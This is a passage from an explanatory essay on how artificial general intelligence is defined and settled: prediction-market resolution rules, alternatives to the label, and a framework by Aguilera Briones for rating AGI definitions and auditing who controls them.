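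Another question, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, lost its judge when its creator deleted their account, and the traders were left to discuss what should count. One suggested copying a market based on a long, adversarial Turing test, but admitted to a "huge bias" because they had bet heavily on "no". Another trader on Manifold called the test useless because many people would fail it if the examiners seriously suspected them of being machines. The traders were choosing the standard after placing their bets, which an advance agreement is meant to prevent.

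Some markets depend only on what a company announces, so nobody has to test a machine. Struct reproduces the rules of one on the betting site Polymarket, which pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI. But people can still argue about whether a statement, such as Brockman's hedged remarks at the Astra launch, counts as an announcement. Huxiu reports that about a week before the launch, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80 percent of the way there. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the market's rules as relying on several sources with no way to break a tie.

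The rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* are stricter. The company has to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-level" isn't enough. Huang's "AGI has arrived" probably wouldn't qualify either, since he didn't say that Nvidia had achieved it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who foresee events correctly and still lose their bets on technicalities like these.

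| Question | What settles it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Judges' verdict on ten tasks at the end of 2027 | Open; in an early forecast, Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance |
| First "weakly general" AI, Metaculus | One system passes four tests | Median forecast in July 2026: September 2027 |
| First general AI, Metaculus | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median forecast in July 2026: November 2030 |
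| Loebner silver medal, Metaculus | The contest awards it | Closed as "Ambiguous" |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027, Polymarket | An official announcement | 12% in early June 2026; ends on 31 December |
| Any company announces AGI, Solflare | An explicit statement by the company | 64% before 2029; 73% before 2031 |

The two open Metaculus questions both use the word "general", but their forecasts are about three years apart because they use different tests. The same forecasters can therefore hold both views consistently. A bet or forecast settles the matter for the people who accepted its terms, and everyone else learns whether a machine met those terms.

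### When a system meets every requirement

The argument about AGI could end without agreement on a threshold if one system passed every serious test at once. People who disagree about whether adulthood begins at 16, 18 or 21 can still agree that a woman of forty is an adult. Suppose a machine did most paid work better than people, learned new skills as efficiently as they do, had no gap in memory or vision, and could cook breakfast in a stranger's kitchen. Brockman and most of his present critics could then agree that it was AGI, though they would disagree about when AGI arrived.

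People would agree that an AI is general only once it met the last of their requirements, which may well be physical work. They would also have to stop adding requirements without good reason.

Some requirements are about a machine's history. Joscha Bach wants a system that was trained on far less text than a person has read. Correct answers, however many, can't show that a system meets this requirement, but its developer could prove it by letting inspectors examine the training records.

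By contrast, no performance could meet John Searle's requirement of understanding, or a requirement of an evolutionary past, if Maudlin insisted on one. People also fail some other requirements, such as success under every possible weighting of the tasks. We can fairly reject those as serious requirements for *general* intelligence, but that reply doesn't work against Searle, because he thought people do understand what they say.

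Even after convergence, a minority would therefore still say that the machine wasn't truly general. They could agree with everyone else about what to expect from it at work but not about whether it had a mind.

### Doing without the label

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. They think talk of AGI helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money. If they are right, a better definition would not solve the problem, and we should stop using the term.

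Some people have tried to replace the term "AGI". According to Huxiu, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it sounds too much like science fiction and prefers "powerful AI". Yann LeCun and his co-authors proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A new name can avoid some of the old one's associations, but somebody still has to decide how powerful or adaptable a system must be to qualify.

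Reporting specific abilities avoids that. AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for Astra, which include 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer and 41.4 percent on a test of automating office processes. An office manager learns more from the last figure than from being told whether Astra is AGI, because she can see that the system would probably fail at much of what she wanted it to do.

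Even a specific figure needs to be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if it is required to succeed 50 percent of the time, but for only 70 minutes if it is required to succeed 80 percent of the time. A company that advertised only the 12-hour figure would mislead most of its customers, even though the figure is true. Somebody also has to choose which abilities to report. A long list of mathematics results with nothing about care work reflects the same priorities as a definition of generality that leaves care work out.

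Planetary scientists can easily do without the label "planet" by giving Pluto's mass, orbit and surface composition. Doctors can describe a patient's brain just as precisely, but the law still requires them to determine whether the patient is dead before a surgeon removes the heart. Giving up the label "AGI" is practical wherever people can base a decision on something else. A hospital could require a certain error rate before letting a machine read scans, and Microsoft and OpenAI used dates. Giving it up is harder for a company whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, because its staff and supporters may want to know whether it has succeeded.

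### Who may decide

Astronomers voted on "planet", legislators on "death", and two companies on what a licence should depend on. J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026) offers a way to ask whether the right people are deciding about AGI. The framework in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* starts by rating a definition low, partial or high on each of five questions:

- Can people turn it into a test whose result they would agree on?
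- Does it require breadth across different areas, which nobody can adjust after seeing how a system did?
- Is it explicit about whether the system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify what to compare the system with?
- Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, since a total would hide the differences between definitions. The definition in OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. The popular definition of AGI as a machine that beats humans at cognitive tasks gets "low" for breadth, autonomy and comparison group.

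A separate audit of power records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. Under the AGI clause before October 2025, OpenAI had written the definition, stood to gain from declaring AGI and had the sole right to declare it. The expert panel added an outside check, but the two companies with money at stake could still change the rules, and they soon did. None of this shows that OpenAI would have made a dishonest declaration. Aguilera Briones stresses that the writer's interest doesn't make a definition wrong, though it does make the definition less suitable as a public standard.

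Huxiu similarly objects that OpenAI, François Chollet, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are defining a standard that their own work will be judged by. A government that copied one of these definitions into law would be letting a company with a stake in the outcome decide when the law applied. Aguilera Briones argues that countries need to be able to contest such definitions, certify systems against them and revise them. Giving this job to a national ministry or a favoured local company wouldn't be enough, because those can have interests too. People affected by a decision would need to be able to see the reasons for it and challenge it.

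The framework doesn't specify who has the right to judge, and its ratings depend on what a definition is for. Aguilera Briones rates definitions on how well they support public verdicts about whether AGI has arrived. A regulator who wanted early warning of danger could reasonably prefer a definition that gave false alarms, though these would be a serious fault in a definition used in a contract.

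Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and another assessor might well rate the charter "low" for comparison, since it doesn't specify which humans a machine has to outperform. The paper includes rules for assigning each rating, so other people could repeat the scoring. Brockman and one of his critics could score the same definitions separately. If their ratings largely matched, they would have a fair way to choose a standard together. If not, they would be arguing about the meaning of "low", "partial" and "high" instead of the meaning of "AGI".
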